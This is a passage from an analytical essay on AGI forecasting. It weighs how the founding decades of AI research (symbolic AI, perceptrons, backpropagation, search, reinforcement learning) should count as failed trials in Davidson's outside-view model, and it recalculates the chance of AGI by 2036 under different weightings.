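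Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, made such networks learn. In his Mark I Perceptron, variable resistors held the weights, and electric motors turned the resistors during training. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow developed a similar network with one layer of weights. His learning rule adjusted each weight in the direction that reduced the error, which is essentially how developers now train networks with billions of weights. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran found that Widrow was successfully applying the rule to antennas and telephone systems by 1969. Some connectionist work was therefore useful within a decade, but as signal processing rather than AI.

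Widrow's rule works because every weight in a one-layer network acts directly on the output. In a deeper network, a weight near the input affects the output only through the neurons that come after it. Backpropagation handles this with the chain rule from calculus. Suppose an input passes through a weight w to a hidden neuron with activity h, and h determines the output y. If E is the error in y, then

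dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, reusing the factors it calculates for every weight further back. Without it, one could nudge each weight separately and rerun the network to see what changed, but a million weights would take a million runs. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as a few runs.

Backpropagation came from outside AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber traces its history in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) and *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). Control theorists, who study how to steer changing systems, had the basic method by about 1960. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus published a simpler derivation that used only the chain rule. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient modern version in his 1970 master's thesis, which included computer code but did not mention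 neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1981, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

Other accounts divide the credit for backpropagation differently. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for calculating derivatives by computer, gives Werbos more credit because his 1974 thesis put the control theorists' method into a formal, step-by-step version. It also mentions an earlier history that named Werbos and the control theorists Bryson and Ho as the first to have backpropagation and left out Linnainmaa. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton agreed in a 2018 interview that many people had invented the method before him, but claimed credit for showing that a network trained this way learns useful representations of its own. Schmidhuber's 2014 survey also credits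 him with this, so the dispute is mostly about whether an early publication or a later demonstration matters more.

For a forecaster, the repeated reinvention of backpropagation matters more than the order in which people found it. Rumelhart's group found the method themselves before learning that David Parker had found it in 1985, and hardly anyone appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it. A present method can therefore resemble founding-era work without drawing much on it. If several people were going to find backpropagation anyway, the early researcher-years spent on it were relevant to AGI but added less than their prominence in the history suggests.

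Backpropagation took another decade to become useful. Its first prominent commercial success was a Bell Labs system for reading handwritten digits, which went into cheque-reading machines in 1996. Even then, Hinton recalled, support vector machines, a rival technique, did better on handwritten digits. Neural networks matched a leading speech recognition system in 2009 and won an image recognition contest by about ten percentage points in 2012. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that someone at the 2012 announcement asked LeCun whether the winning network differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun replied they were "exactly the same".

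### The perceptron controversy

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, then only a simulation on an IBM computer, at a press event in Washington. According to Olazaran, the program learned to classify squares as being on the left or the right of a field, and was right 97 times out of 100. It could not have distinguished a square from a triangle of the same size, because it classified images by how much they overlapped. The New York Times nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

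Symbolic researchers thought Rosenblatt was overselling his work, and one of them called him "a press agent's dream". Minsky, a former schoolmate, argued against him at conferences. He and Papert then spent several years working out what perceptrons could not do, partly because they thought neural networks were taking money and energy from better research.

The simplest example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a neuron fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than t. But then the two weights add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights works. A second layer solves the problem, but in the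 1960s nobody had a good way to train one.

Neural network researchers already knew that one-layer networks were limited. Rosenblatt had repeatedly pointed out that his one-layer machines couldn't tell whether a figure was all in one piece. His colleague David Block wrote in a 1970 reply to *Perceptrons* that enthusiasts had always regarded one layer as a "temporary handhold" on the way to more complex networks. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics but irrelevant to the networks he had been building.

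The book came too late to drive many established researchers out of neural networks. The three main American groups were Rosenblatt's, Widrow's and one at the Stanford Research Institute. Widrow had moved to signal processing after trouble with his neural machines in the mid-1960s. The Stanford Research Institute group gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and then built the symbolic robot Shakey. Only Rosenblatt, who died in a boating accident in 1971, was still at work, on a perceptron he hoped would see, hear and speak. He had already failed to get the money he wanted, according to Marvin Denicoff, a Navy official who helped fund AI. The Navy typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions.

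The book probably did more to discourage newcomers. In 1981 Minsky said that it had stopped papers on perceptrons and that no significant one had appeared for ten years. He was exaggerating. In the 1970s Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson worked on neural networks in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. But most of this work moved towards neuroscience and psychology. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

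Papert (1988) conceded that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) traces that reading to the institutional rise of symbolic AI, which had the money and authority to make it prevail. A small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding that ARPA and the Air Force granted from 1964 to 1974.

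Olazaran plays down the technical reasons for abandoning perceptrons because his general theory is that scientific controversies end when one side gathers more resources. But the technical reasons were also strong. Block himself admitted that work on four-layer networks had been difficult and that no existing perceptron could compete with a mouse. A reader commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, a LessWrong post, adds that early computers saved money by reusing a small amount of circuitry for every calculation, while networks with many parallel connections would have needed an unaffordable amount.

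The lost effort was probably small compared with the whole field's. If the book kept fifty people a year out of neural networks from 1969 through 1985, it diverted 850 researcher-years, or about 5% of the middle estimate of 16,000 for the founding decades. Fifty is a guess, but the true number would have to be several times higher for the book to account for most of the neglect of neural networks.

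### What the citation evidence measures

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the whole rivalry between connectionist and symbolic AI. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and found 106,278 connectionist publications using terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine", and 65,522 symbolic ones using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp". They then compared how many publications each group cited for different periods between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the size of the database.

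Connectionist work led in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic work led from about the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work has led again since the mid-1990s. Most of the founding decades' researcher-years therefore fall in the symbolic period.

This result depends partly on the search terms. "Tree search" and "minimax", a method for choosing moves in games, count as symbolic, although many recent game-playing programs combine them with neural networks. Neither list includes "reinforcement learning" or the hidden Markov models that IBM's speech group used, so the study leaves out two of the main ways learning methods survived. Researchers also held conferences on "self-organisation" around 1960, and a search for modern terms may miss their papers. Citations also measure attention, which can differ a good deal from the number of people doing the research.

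In a second analysis, Cardon and colleagues took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked the 100 most-cited authors whenever papers cited them together. An algorithm divided the network into two communities, one with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon and the other with Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart. But the founders' community also included Hubert Dreyfus and Brooks, two of the best-known critics of symbolic AI. Papers cite opponents together as well as allies, so the network is better evidence of who took part in the same debates than of whose methods descend from whose.

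### Search, reward and prediction

Tree search, the method of the Logic Theorist, is the founders' clearest contribution to present systems, although researchers outside AI found similar methods. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that A*, the route-finding algorithm the Stanford Research Institute developed for Shakey, is closely related to an earlier algorithm by Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with AI. Haigh adds that much AI work on search differed little from other mathematical work on optimisation.

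Search was useful for finding routes by the late 1960s, and later for games. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by combining tree search with neural networks. The networks suggested promising moves and judged positions, replacing the kind of hand-written rules of thumb that Newell and Simon had used to guide search. Language models rely less on search, because they usually write their answers one word after another.

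Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to reward, goes back to Samuel's checkers program. The program scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It compared that score with the one it found by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Sutton developed the general theory of this kind of learning in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, a program that learned by playing against itself reached a nearly world-class level at backgammon. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to improve language models.

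Samuel's checkers program is hard to classify. He attended the Dartmouth workshop but developed the program at IBM. Cardon and colleagues mention it alongside the artificial "toy" worlds of symbolic AI, yet its method of adjusting weights is closer to Widrow's. Reinforcement learning also drew on Richard Bellman's work on optimal decisions and on studies of animal learning, both from outside AI. In 1951, before he turned to symbolic methods, Minsky built a network that learned from reward.

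Next-word prediction came from IBM's speech group, which chose between similar-sounding words by estimating how likely each was to follow the previous word. By the end of the 1990s, dictation programs on home computers relied on this approach. Today's language models use far more elaborate neural networks instead of a table of probabilities, but the basic task is still to predict the next word.

### Symbolic tools inside learned systems

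Defenders of symbolic AI have usually pointed to its by-products. Haigh argues that early AI did most for computing by building infrastructure. McCarthy invented Lisp and garbage collection. He also proposed adding recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, to the language Algol, and it spread from there to many other languages. He advocated selling computing power from large central facilities, like electricity. That idea failed in the 1960s, but cloud computing now works this way, and many developers use it to train and run AI models.

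The idea behind expert systems, automating decisions with explicit rules, lasted longer than their reputation suggests. According to Communications of the ACM, companies used it during the 1990s under the name "business logic", and it became central to network security. That makes the work useful, but not necessarily relevant to AGI. Cardon and colleagues describe Cyc, an ambitious attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, as a system that everyone in AI admired and nobody used.

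Mathematics offers better evidence that symbols matter to present AI. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. McCarthy wrote about checking proofs by computer in the early 1960s, and Robin Milner built an influential checker at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory in about 1972. But the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had started work on his system, Automath, in 1967, and much of the theory came from logicians. Lean, the checker that many AI researchers now use, dates from 2013. The Logic Theorist also had little influence on later programs that search for proofs. Haigh cites the historian Stephanie Dick's finding that these programs were far more capable, but that their makers did not claim they imitated human thought or call them AI.

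Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines most of these strands. A neural network suggests proof steps, tree search explores them, Lean checks the result, and reinforcement learning improves the network using the successful proofs. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025 the company Harmonic reached gold-medal standard with proofs checked by Lean.

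The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic components, and he sees systems like AlphaProof as vindication. In 2025 he made the same argument about language models that had improved partly by writing and running code. Programming languages manipulate symbols by explicit rules, so in his view the laboratories have quietly adopted the approach they used to dismiss.

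One reply is that these systems use symbols very differently from the way symbolic AI did. In AlphaProof, the network learns how to search for a proof instead of following handwritten reasoning, and the symbolic part checks what it finds. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. Formal checking makes a result more trustworthy and provides a reliable reward for training, but these results suggest that a model can do difficult mathematics without it.

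Marcus is right that explicit symbols remain useful, and his critics are right that hand-written knowledge has mostly disappeared. A forecaster who accepts both points would give more weight to founding-era work on search, proof and programming languages, and continue to give little weight to work on expert systems.

| Component | Main origins | Early practical success |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Cybernetics, then Rosenblatt and Widrow | 1960s, signal processing |
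| Backpropagation | Control theory and numerical computing | 1996, reading cheques |
| Next-word prediction | IBM's speech group | 1990s, dictation |
| Reinforcement learning | Samuel at IBM, decision theory and psychology | 1990s, backgammon |
| Tree search | Newell, Simon and Shaw, with similar work outside AI | 1960s, finding routes |
| Proof checking | Mathematicians and logicians, with some work at Stanford's AI laboratory | 2000s, checking major theorems |

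Of the six components, only tree search came mainly from the four founders, who did much less of the work on learning. Most of what survives came from their rivals or from other fields. This weakens the case for giving the founders' years extra weight, because that case relies on the ability of a few people.

### How much of the effort bears on current methods

Nobody has recorded how the founding decades' researcher-years were divided between topics, so any figure starts from a guess. Suppose that, of 16,000 researcher-years, 10% (1,600) went on neural networks and other learning methods, 20% (3,200) on search, automated proof and programming tools, and 70% (11,200) on hand-written knowledge and everything else. The 10% may be too high, since neural network research in the 1970s was small and mostly outside AI, and the researcher-years of the early 1980s came largely from the expert systems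 boom.

| If AGI comes from | Founding-era work that bears on it | Share of researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Learned networks alone | Neural networks and learning | 10% |
| Learned networks with symbolic tools | The above, plus search, proof and programming tools | 30% |
| Systems that also need large stores of hand-written knowledge | Nearly all of it | Close to 100% |
| A method nobody has yet tried | Perhaps none | Close to 0% |

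The most reasonable range is 10% to 30%, because present systems combine learned networks with symbolic tools in varying proportions. But the share also depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The membership and conference figures leave out much of pattern recognition, cybernetics and Soviet research, where learning methods were more common. In 1965, for example, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Soviet Ukraine published a method for training networks with several layers. If including the missing groups adds 16,000 researcher-years, and half of those went to learning methods, the relevant work rises to between 9,600 and 12,800 of 32,000 researcher-years, or 30% to 40%.

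A broader count therefore raises both the amount of early effort and the share of it that is relevant to today's methods. A forecaster who leaves these groups out of the headcount can't fairly credit the founding decades with backpropagation or next-word prediction.

The route to AGI matters even more than the count. If AGI needs explicit common-sense knowledge, the years spent on frames and expert systems may prove to be early work on a necessary part. If Sutton is right that language models will give way to systems that learn from their own experience, Samuel's checkers program will look more important than IBM's work on predicting words. And if AGI requires a method nobody has tried, most of the recent researcher-years may prove as irrelevant as those of the 1960s.

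## What the founders' failure to build AGI is evidence of

A researcher-year can contribute a great deal to today's AI and still provide almost no evidence about how hard AGI is. Nobody could reasonably have expected Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis on backpropagation to produce AGI, so its failure to do so is hardly evidence that AGI is difficult. Conversely, an engineer who trains a bigger copy of an existing network may contribute no new idea, but if size is all the network lacks, the attempt has a real chance of success and its failure is informative.

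A quality weight can measure a researcher-year's input or its evidence. The input weight is how much the year advanced the field. The evidential weight is how many ordinary failed years its failure counts for, which depends on its chance of success. Suppose an ordinary year succeeds with a small chance p and a better one with chance kp. The better year fails with probability 1 − kp, which is almost exactly (1 − p)^k, the probability that k ordinary years all fail. If p is 1/1000 and k is 3, both are about 99.7%.

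In the growth model behind Davidson's proportional trials, the two weights are equal because every 1% advance in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. They differ when success also depends on something research alone did not provide, such as a large enough computer.

### Whether the failure of exceptional people shows that a problem is hard

If McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon spent their careers on AGI without reaching it, the problem is probably very hard. The same failure by mediocre researchers would have been weaker evidence of that.

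To show how failure should change beliefs, Davidson imagines a button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, the chance is 1%. If you press the button once and hear nothing, the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%, because silence is much less likely after heads than after tails.

Now suppose that the wire was loose and had only a 10% chance of making contact. Silence is then 92% likely after heads and 99.9% likely after tails, so hearing nothing lowers the probability of heads only to 48%. Pressing the button more skilfully would not help if the wire was loose. Similarly, exceptional skill would do little to help a researcher whose machine was a million times too small.

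But talent makes some difference. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal probability to three views of AGI: that a clever program could achieve it on the machines of the time, that it needs far larger machines but is fairly easy once they exist, and that it is hard even then. On the first view, ordinary researchers had a 50% chance of finding the program by 1985, and exceptional ones had a 90% chance. On the other two, nobody had any chance of achieving AGI by then.

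| View of AGI | Before any research | After ordinary researchers fail | After exceptional researchers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clever program is enough | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| Needs far larger machines, then fairly easy | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| Hard even with far larger machines | 33% | 40% | 48% |

The founders' ability makes their failure much stronger evidence against the first view, which McCarthy held. It doesn't help distinguish the other two, which stay equally likely however able the researchers were. Someone forecasting AGI with the computers of 2026 mainly wants to know which of those two is right. The intuition that exceptional people's work should count for more is therefore sound, but it mostly helps settle whether the first view is true, which no longer matters much.

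### Two routes to AGI

The same problem arises when researchers try one approach and a forecaster wants to know about another. Davidson leaves it to future research to model several possible routes to AGI, but his update rule extends easily to such models.

Suppose AGI could come from symbolic rules or from large-scale learning, and each route has its own unknown chance of success per trial. A forecaster gives each route a first-trial probability of 1/100, with one virtual success. Researchers make 100 symbolic trials, all of which fail, before anyone seriously tries large-scale learning.

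If the two chances are independent, the estimate for symbolic rules falls to 1/200, but the estimate for learning stays at 1/100. The chance of AGI within the next 20 learning trials is then 20/119, or 16.8%. If the two chances are certain to be the same, every symbolic failure also counts as a failure for learning. Both estimates fall to 1/200, and the chance of AGI within the next 20 learning trials falls to 20/219, or 9.1%.

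A forecaster may also be unsure whether the two chances are the same. Let c be the probability that they are. The symbolic failures do not change c, because they were equally likely in either case. The estimate for the next learning trial is therefore c/200 + (1 − c)/100.

| Probability that the chances are the same (c) | Estimate for the next learning trial | Chance of AGI in 20 learning trials | Learning failures that would have the same effect on the estimate |
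|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | 1/100 | 16.8% | 0 |
| 25% | 1/114 | 14.9% | 14 |
| 50% | 1/133 | 13.0% | 33 |
| 100% (full link) | 1/200 | 9.1% | 100 |

The last column gives the evidential weight. With n symbolic failures and a first-trial probability of 1/N, each failure counts as

cN/(N + (1 − c)n)

learning failures. This is less than c, and it shrinks as symbolic failures accumulate. After many failures, nearly all the remaining hope for learning rests on the possibility that the two chances are unrelated, and further symbolic failures have no bearing on that possibility. If c is 50%, the estimate for learning can't fall below 1/200, even after a million symbolic failures.

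No link and a full link are both hard to believe. Davidson considers the no-link assumption in the opposite setting, where AGI requires researchers to achieve several separate goals. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one goal remains, but only 0.8% if three independent goals remain and researchers have worked on all three since 1956. That holds even if researchers have already achieved 997 of 1,000 goals, because when goals are independent, those successes are no evidence that the other three may be easier than they look. Davidson notes that assuming independence is aggressive.

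One reason to expect a link between the two routes is that any general intelligence needs common sense, perception and language. Some of the difficulty the founders had with these abilities may have been inherent in them, but part of it came from having to write everything down by hand, which learning avoids. A value of c between 25% and 50% seems reasonable, though it is only a judgement. On the numbers above, a symbolic failure would then count for between a seventh and a third as much as a learning failure.

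The founding decades also included some research on learning. If that research made up 10 of the 100 trials, the no-link estimate would be 1/110 instead of 1/100. But this calculation counts Rosenblatt's tiny machine as an attempt at large-scale learning.

### What the founders expected

The founders' own forecasts show that they badly underestimated the problem. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He expected that within a "visible future" they would handle the full range of problems that human minds can. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), includes four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music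 that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*), about thirty years later than Simon had predicted. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon's talk drew heavy criticism at the time from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman. The Chessprogramming wiki's page on Herbert Simon quotes someone who remembered reading about the RAND chess program behind the forecast and laughing, because he "knew too much about chess".

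Other early forecasts were similar. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals to read them in context. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design its own successors would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

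Muehlhauser also found that later writers often exaggerate this optimism. The best-known example is Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Communications of the ACM dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers in person. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". McCarthy's estimate in 1977 was "five to 500 years".

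One could argue that the founders' misjudgement makes their failure more informative, since a failure that surprises experts should change more minds than one they expected. Someone who gave AGI an even chance within 25 years of 1956 would have started with an annual chance of 1/26. After thirty years of failure, that estimate would fall by more than half, to 1/56. Davidson's central estimate falls only from 1/300 to 1/330 over the same period.

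But the founders' failure is surprising only to someone who shared their optimism. Davidson observes that a forecaster who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures ends up exactly where one who starts at 1/20 and has seen none already is. Anyone who starts at 1/300, because ambitious research projects usually take a long time, has already allowed for the founders being wrong.

The founders' misjudgement may also make their failure less informative, because people who misunderstand a problem are less likely to solve it on any given trial. A 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes says the early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. McCarthy was disappointed that Deep Blue won through computing power instead of understanding, according to Communications of the ACM. If a machine with no general intelligence could win at chess, the decades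 in which chess programs lost were also poor evidence about general intelligence.

Chess also shows that counting failures can produce a very bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster had read Simon's prediction as an even chance within ten years and then counted each year without a computer champion as a failure. By 1997 the forecaster would have counted 39 failures and put the chance for that year at 1 in 50. Computing power was a much better guide. Davidson says his framework is less useful when a forecaster can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, and chess programs had ratings that anyone could follow.

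On balance, the founders' misjudgement should reduce the weight we give their years as evidence. It is better evidence of how far to trust confident insiders than of how hard AGI is.

Many of the founders' colleagues were less optimistic. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Most of them therefore did not expect AGI by the end of 1985, 13 years after the survey. Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI papers contain no forecast, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one.

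### What an isolated forecaster could know

Davidson's isolated forecaster has heard nothing about AI research since 1956 except its inputs and the fact that it has not produced AGI. The forecaster can also use general facts, such as the long record of scientific progress and the view of most experts that AGI is feasible in principle. Davidson excludes evidence about the methods and achievements of AI research, estimates of the computation AGI needs, and researchers' beliefs about when it will arrive. These rules exclude most of the arguments for changing the weight of the founding decades.

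| Fact | Kind of fact | Could the isolated forecaster use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers each year | Input | Yes |
| Computing power that AI programs used | Input | Yes |
| Founders' records before they entered AI | Arguably an input | Probably |
| Lisp, heuristic search and the Turing Awards | Achievements | No |
| Simon's and Minsky's forecasts | Researchers' beliefs | No |
| Computing power that AGI needs | Estimate of what AGI requires | No |
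| Symbolic AI did not lead to today's strongest systems | Method | No |

The researchers' ability could count as an input, since Davidson wanted growth figures that controlled for quality. But the evidence of that ability would have to come from outside AI, such as Simon's book on organisations rather than the Logic Theorist.

An isolated forecaster can at least partly consider the founders' ability, the main reason for extra weight, but not the main reason for a discount, which is that most of them took a route that did not lead to today's systems. A forecaster in this position who adjusted the weights at all would therefore tend to raise them, while someone who knew the whole history would tend to lower them.

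Discounting the earliest years does pass the test, because AGI presumably takes several steps and nobody could have completed them all in a year or two. Davidson accepts that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957, and suggests a start date of 1966 for anyone who thinks AGI had no chance in the first ten years. But he argues that someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of AGI should not still think its chances were low thirty years after 1956. So the isolated forecaster could discount the 1950s but not the 1980s. Moravec would have discounted both, because computers still had far too little computing power.

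Davidson himself does not apply the test strictly. He excludes estimates of the computation AGI needs, but his alternative start date of 2000 makes little sense without such an estimate. His isolated forecaster also knows that AI became a serious scientific field, which was not certain in 1956. His analysis therefore already uses some hindsight, which weakens any objection to using more.

### How much hindsight to use in 2026

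The best reply to the isolation test is that nobody in 2026 is isolated. A forecaster who knows that the strongest AI systems learned from data, and that hand-written rules play little part in them, has no reason to ignore this. Davidson would agree, since he says people should rely on his prior less as they become more confident in other evidence. He adds that such a prior would be useless for predicting the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it.

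The history of methods is less decisive than an announced date, however. Symbolic AI did not lead directly to today's strongest systems, but it is still uncertain whether learning will lead from those systems to AGI. Hindsight is therefore a good reason to treat symbolic AI's failures as weak evidence about learning, but not to assume that learning will succeed.

Hindsight has also been wrong before. In 1975 most AI researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end. A forecaster who shared that view would have excluded Rosenblatt's years as misdirected and counted the symbolic years in full, the reverse of what looks right now. Muehlhauser finds the 1965 report by Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, largely correct and impressive, and guesses that it would have persuaded him then, but he admits that he can't know how it would read to someone unaware of the next fifty years.

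A forecaster who restarts the count of failures with each new approach learns nothing from the approaches that failed before. Suppose researchers try four approaches and each fails after 50 trials. If the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success and every failure counts, the estimated chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/300. If the count restarts with each approach, the estimate after the fourth failed approach is 1/150, the same as after the first. A link of 25% to 50% between approaches avoids this, because some of the evidence from each failed approach carries over to the next.

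A forecaster can also count learning's success twice. In the two-route example with c at 50%, the chance of AGI within 20 learning trials is 13%. Suppose learning's recent progress is twice as likely if AGI will arrive within those 20 trials as if it won't. Updating on that progress doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 23%. A forecaster who first drops the link because learning has done so well starts from 16.8% and ends at 29%, having counted the same progress twice. It is safer to choose the link from general considerations before updating on the progress.

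The outside view is left with a starting probability based on comparable projects, the growth in effort, and a modest correction for failure. Davidson thinks the failure should stop people from being confident that AGI is very near, but can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% unless they already expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years. His central estimate for 2036 was 8.0% given no AGI by 2020, and 4.6% given none by 2025. Someone who came out of isolation in 2026 could reasonably begin at about 4.6%, but would then have to consider seventy years of evidence about what AI systems can do.

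## How each weighting changes the number of trials already spent

A forecaster who gives founding researcher-years a different weight still has to convert that weight into a number of failed trials. Surprisingly, multiplying the founders' work by ten can lower that number, and dividing it by ten can raise it.

### The sum with a plain headcount

Under Davidson's proportional count, each 1% increase in total researcher-years is one trial. If the total grows from R₁ to R₂, the number of trials is the number of times you have to multiply R₁ by 1.01 to reach R₂:

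trials = ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(1.01)

Only the ratio matters, so a tenfold increase is always about 231 trials.

Growth of 11% a year from the start of 1956 to the start of 2020 multiplies the total by 1.11⁶⁴, or about 796, which gives n = 671 failed trials. Sixteen more years at the same rate multiply the total by a further factor of 5.3, which gives m = 168 new trials by 2036.

The first-trial probability needs converting too. Davidson's central value of 1/300 for a calendar year means an even chance of AGI within 299 years. At his typical growth rate of 4.3%, a year brings 4.23 trials, so an even chance takes 299 × 4.23 = 1,265 trials. This is b, the number of virtual failures in the record before research begins. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

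P = m/(b + n + m) = 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

This matches Davidson's 8%. It is also the same calculation as the earlier one, which used a year of typical growth as the unit, because dividing 671 and 168 by 4.23 gives the 159 failures and 40 new trials used there.

The correct first-trial probability for repeating Davidson's calculation is 1/300. Epoch AI's explainer gives it as 4%, but that is his probability of AGI by 2036 when trials are calendar years. Using 4% in the formula would raise the result from 8% to 18%.

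The result also depends on the 4.3% growth rate, which is an average for all American research. Such an average could combine a few big fields growing at 1% with many small ones growing at 8%, according to a note in the version of the report that Open Philanthropy published. If a typical field grows at 8.6%, b nearly doubles to 2,479 and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 5.1%.

### Ten times the weight, or a tenth

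Weighting the founding decades requires the number of researcher-years, including those accumulated by 1956. Davidson assumes that this total was already growing at the same rate as the yearly number of researchers. If ten people worked on AI in 1956 and added 11% to the existing total, that total was 10/0.11, or about 91 researcher-years.

On this curve, the founding decades add 1,990 researcher-years, bringing the total to 2,081 at the end of 1985. The next 34 years add 70,242, and the 16 years after that add 311,778. The curve's figure for the founding decades is well below the 6,000 to 31,000 that membership and attendance figures suggest, but using it keeps the sums comparable with Davidson's.

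If a founding researcher-year counts for ten later ones and the starting stock stays at 91, the total at the start of 2020 becomes 91 + 19,900 + 70,242, or about 90,200 instead of 72,300. Failed trials rise only from 671 to 693, because an increase of a quarter in the total amounts to about 22 compounded steps of 1%. New trials fall from 168 to 150, because the same future work is now a smaller percentage of what came before. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 7.1%.

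If the forecaster also gives the starting stock the tenfold weight, the stock rises to 909 and the total grows only a hundredfold by 2020 instead of 796-fold. This gives 463 failed trials, 208 fewer than with a headcount. The table shows all the cases, with probabilities calculated from unrounded figures.

| Weight on the founding decades | Failed trials, 1956–1985 | Failed trials, 1986–2019 | All failed trials | New trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
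|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (headcount) | 315 | 357 | 671 | 168 | 8.0% |
| 10, starting stock unchanged | 542 | 151 | 693 | 150 | 7.1% |
| 10, starting stock included | 315 | 148 | 463 | 149 | 8.0% |
| 0.1, starting stock unchanged | 117 | 552 | 669 | 170 | 8.1% |
| 0.1, starting stock included | 315 | 585 | 900 | 170 | 7.3% |
| Count starts at the end of 1985 | 0 | 357 | 357 | 168 | 9.4% |

When the weight applies to the starting stock, the founding decades contain 315 trials at any weight, because multiplying the 1956 and 1985 totals by the same number doesn't change their ratio. The weight then affects only the trials after 1985. With a weight of ten, the field grows from a base ten times as large, so the same later work is a smaller proportional increase and adds 148 trials instead of 357. With a weight of 0.1, the base is a tenth as large and the later work adds 585 trials.

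How to treat the starting stock depends on why the founding decades are weighted differently. If the reason is that McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were exceptionally able, the weight belongs on their work from 1956 on, and the stock should stay at 91. If the reason is that early computers were too small for any method, the discount applies at least as strongly to work before 1956, when there were hardly any computers. The first forecaster therefore gets 7.1% and the second 7.3%. Both results are slightly below the headcount figure, even though one forecaster multiplies by ten and the other divides by ten.

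The second result looks wrong because someone who thinks small machines made early failures weak evidence ends up with 229 more failures. The formula takes the discount as a measure of how much the early work contributed, so it treats AI as a field that grew from almost nothing and failed at every step. A forecaster who thinks the early failures are weak evidence should discount the trials instead of the researcher-years.

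A tenfold weight is also far above the range of about 0.7 to 2 that is consistent with the evidence on ability. Within that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 stays between 7.9% and 8.1%, with or without the starting stock.

Like any dispute over past failures, the choice of weight matters most to people who initially thought AGI might be easy.

| Weight on the founding decades | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
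|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (headcount) | 3.3% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| 10, starting stock unchanged | 3.0% | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| 10, starting stock included | 3.1% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| 0.1, starting stock unchanged | 3.4% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.1, starting stock included | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
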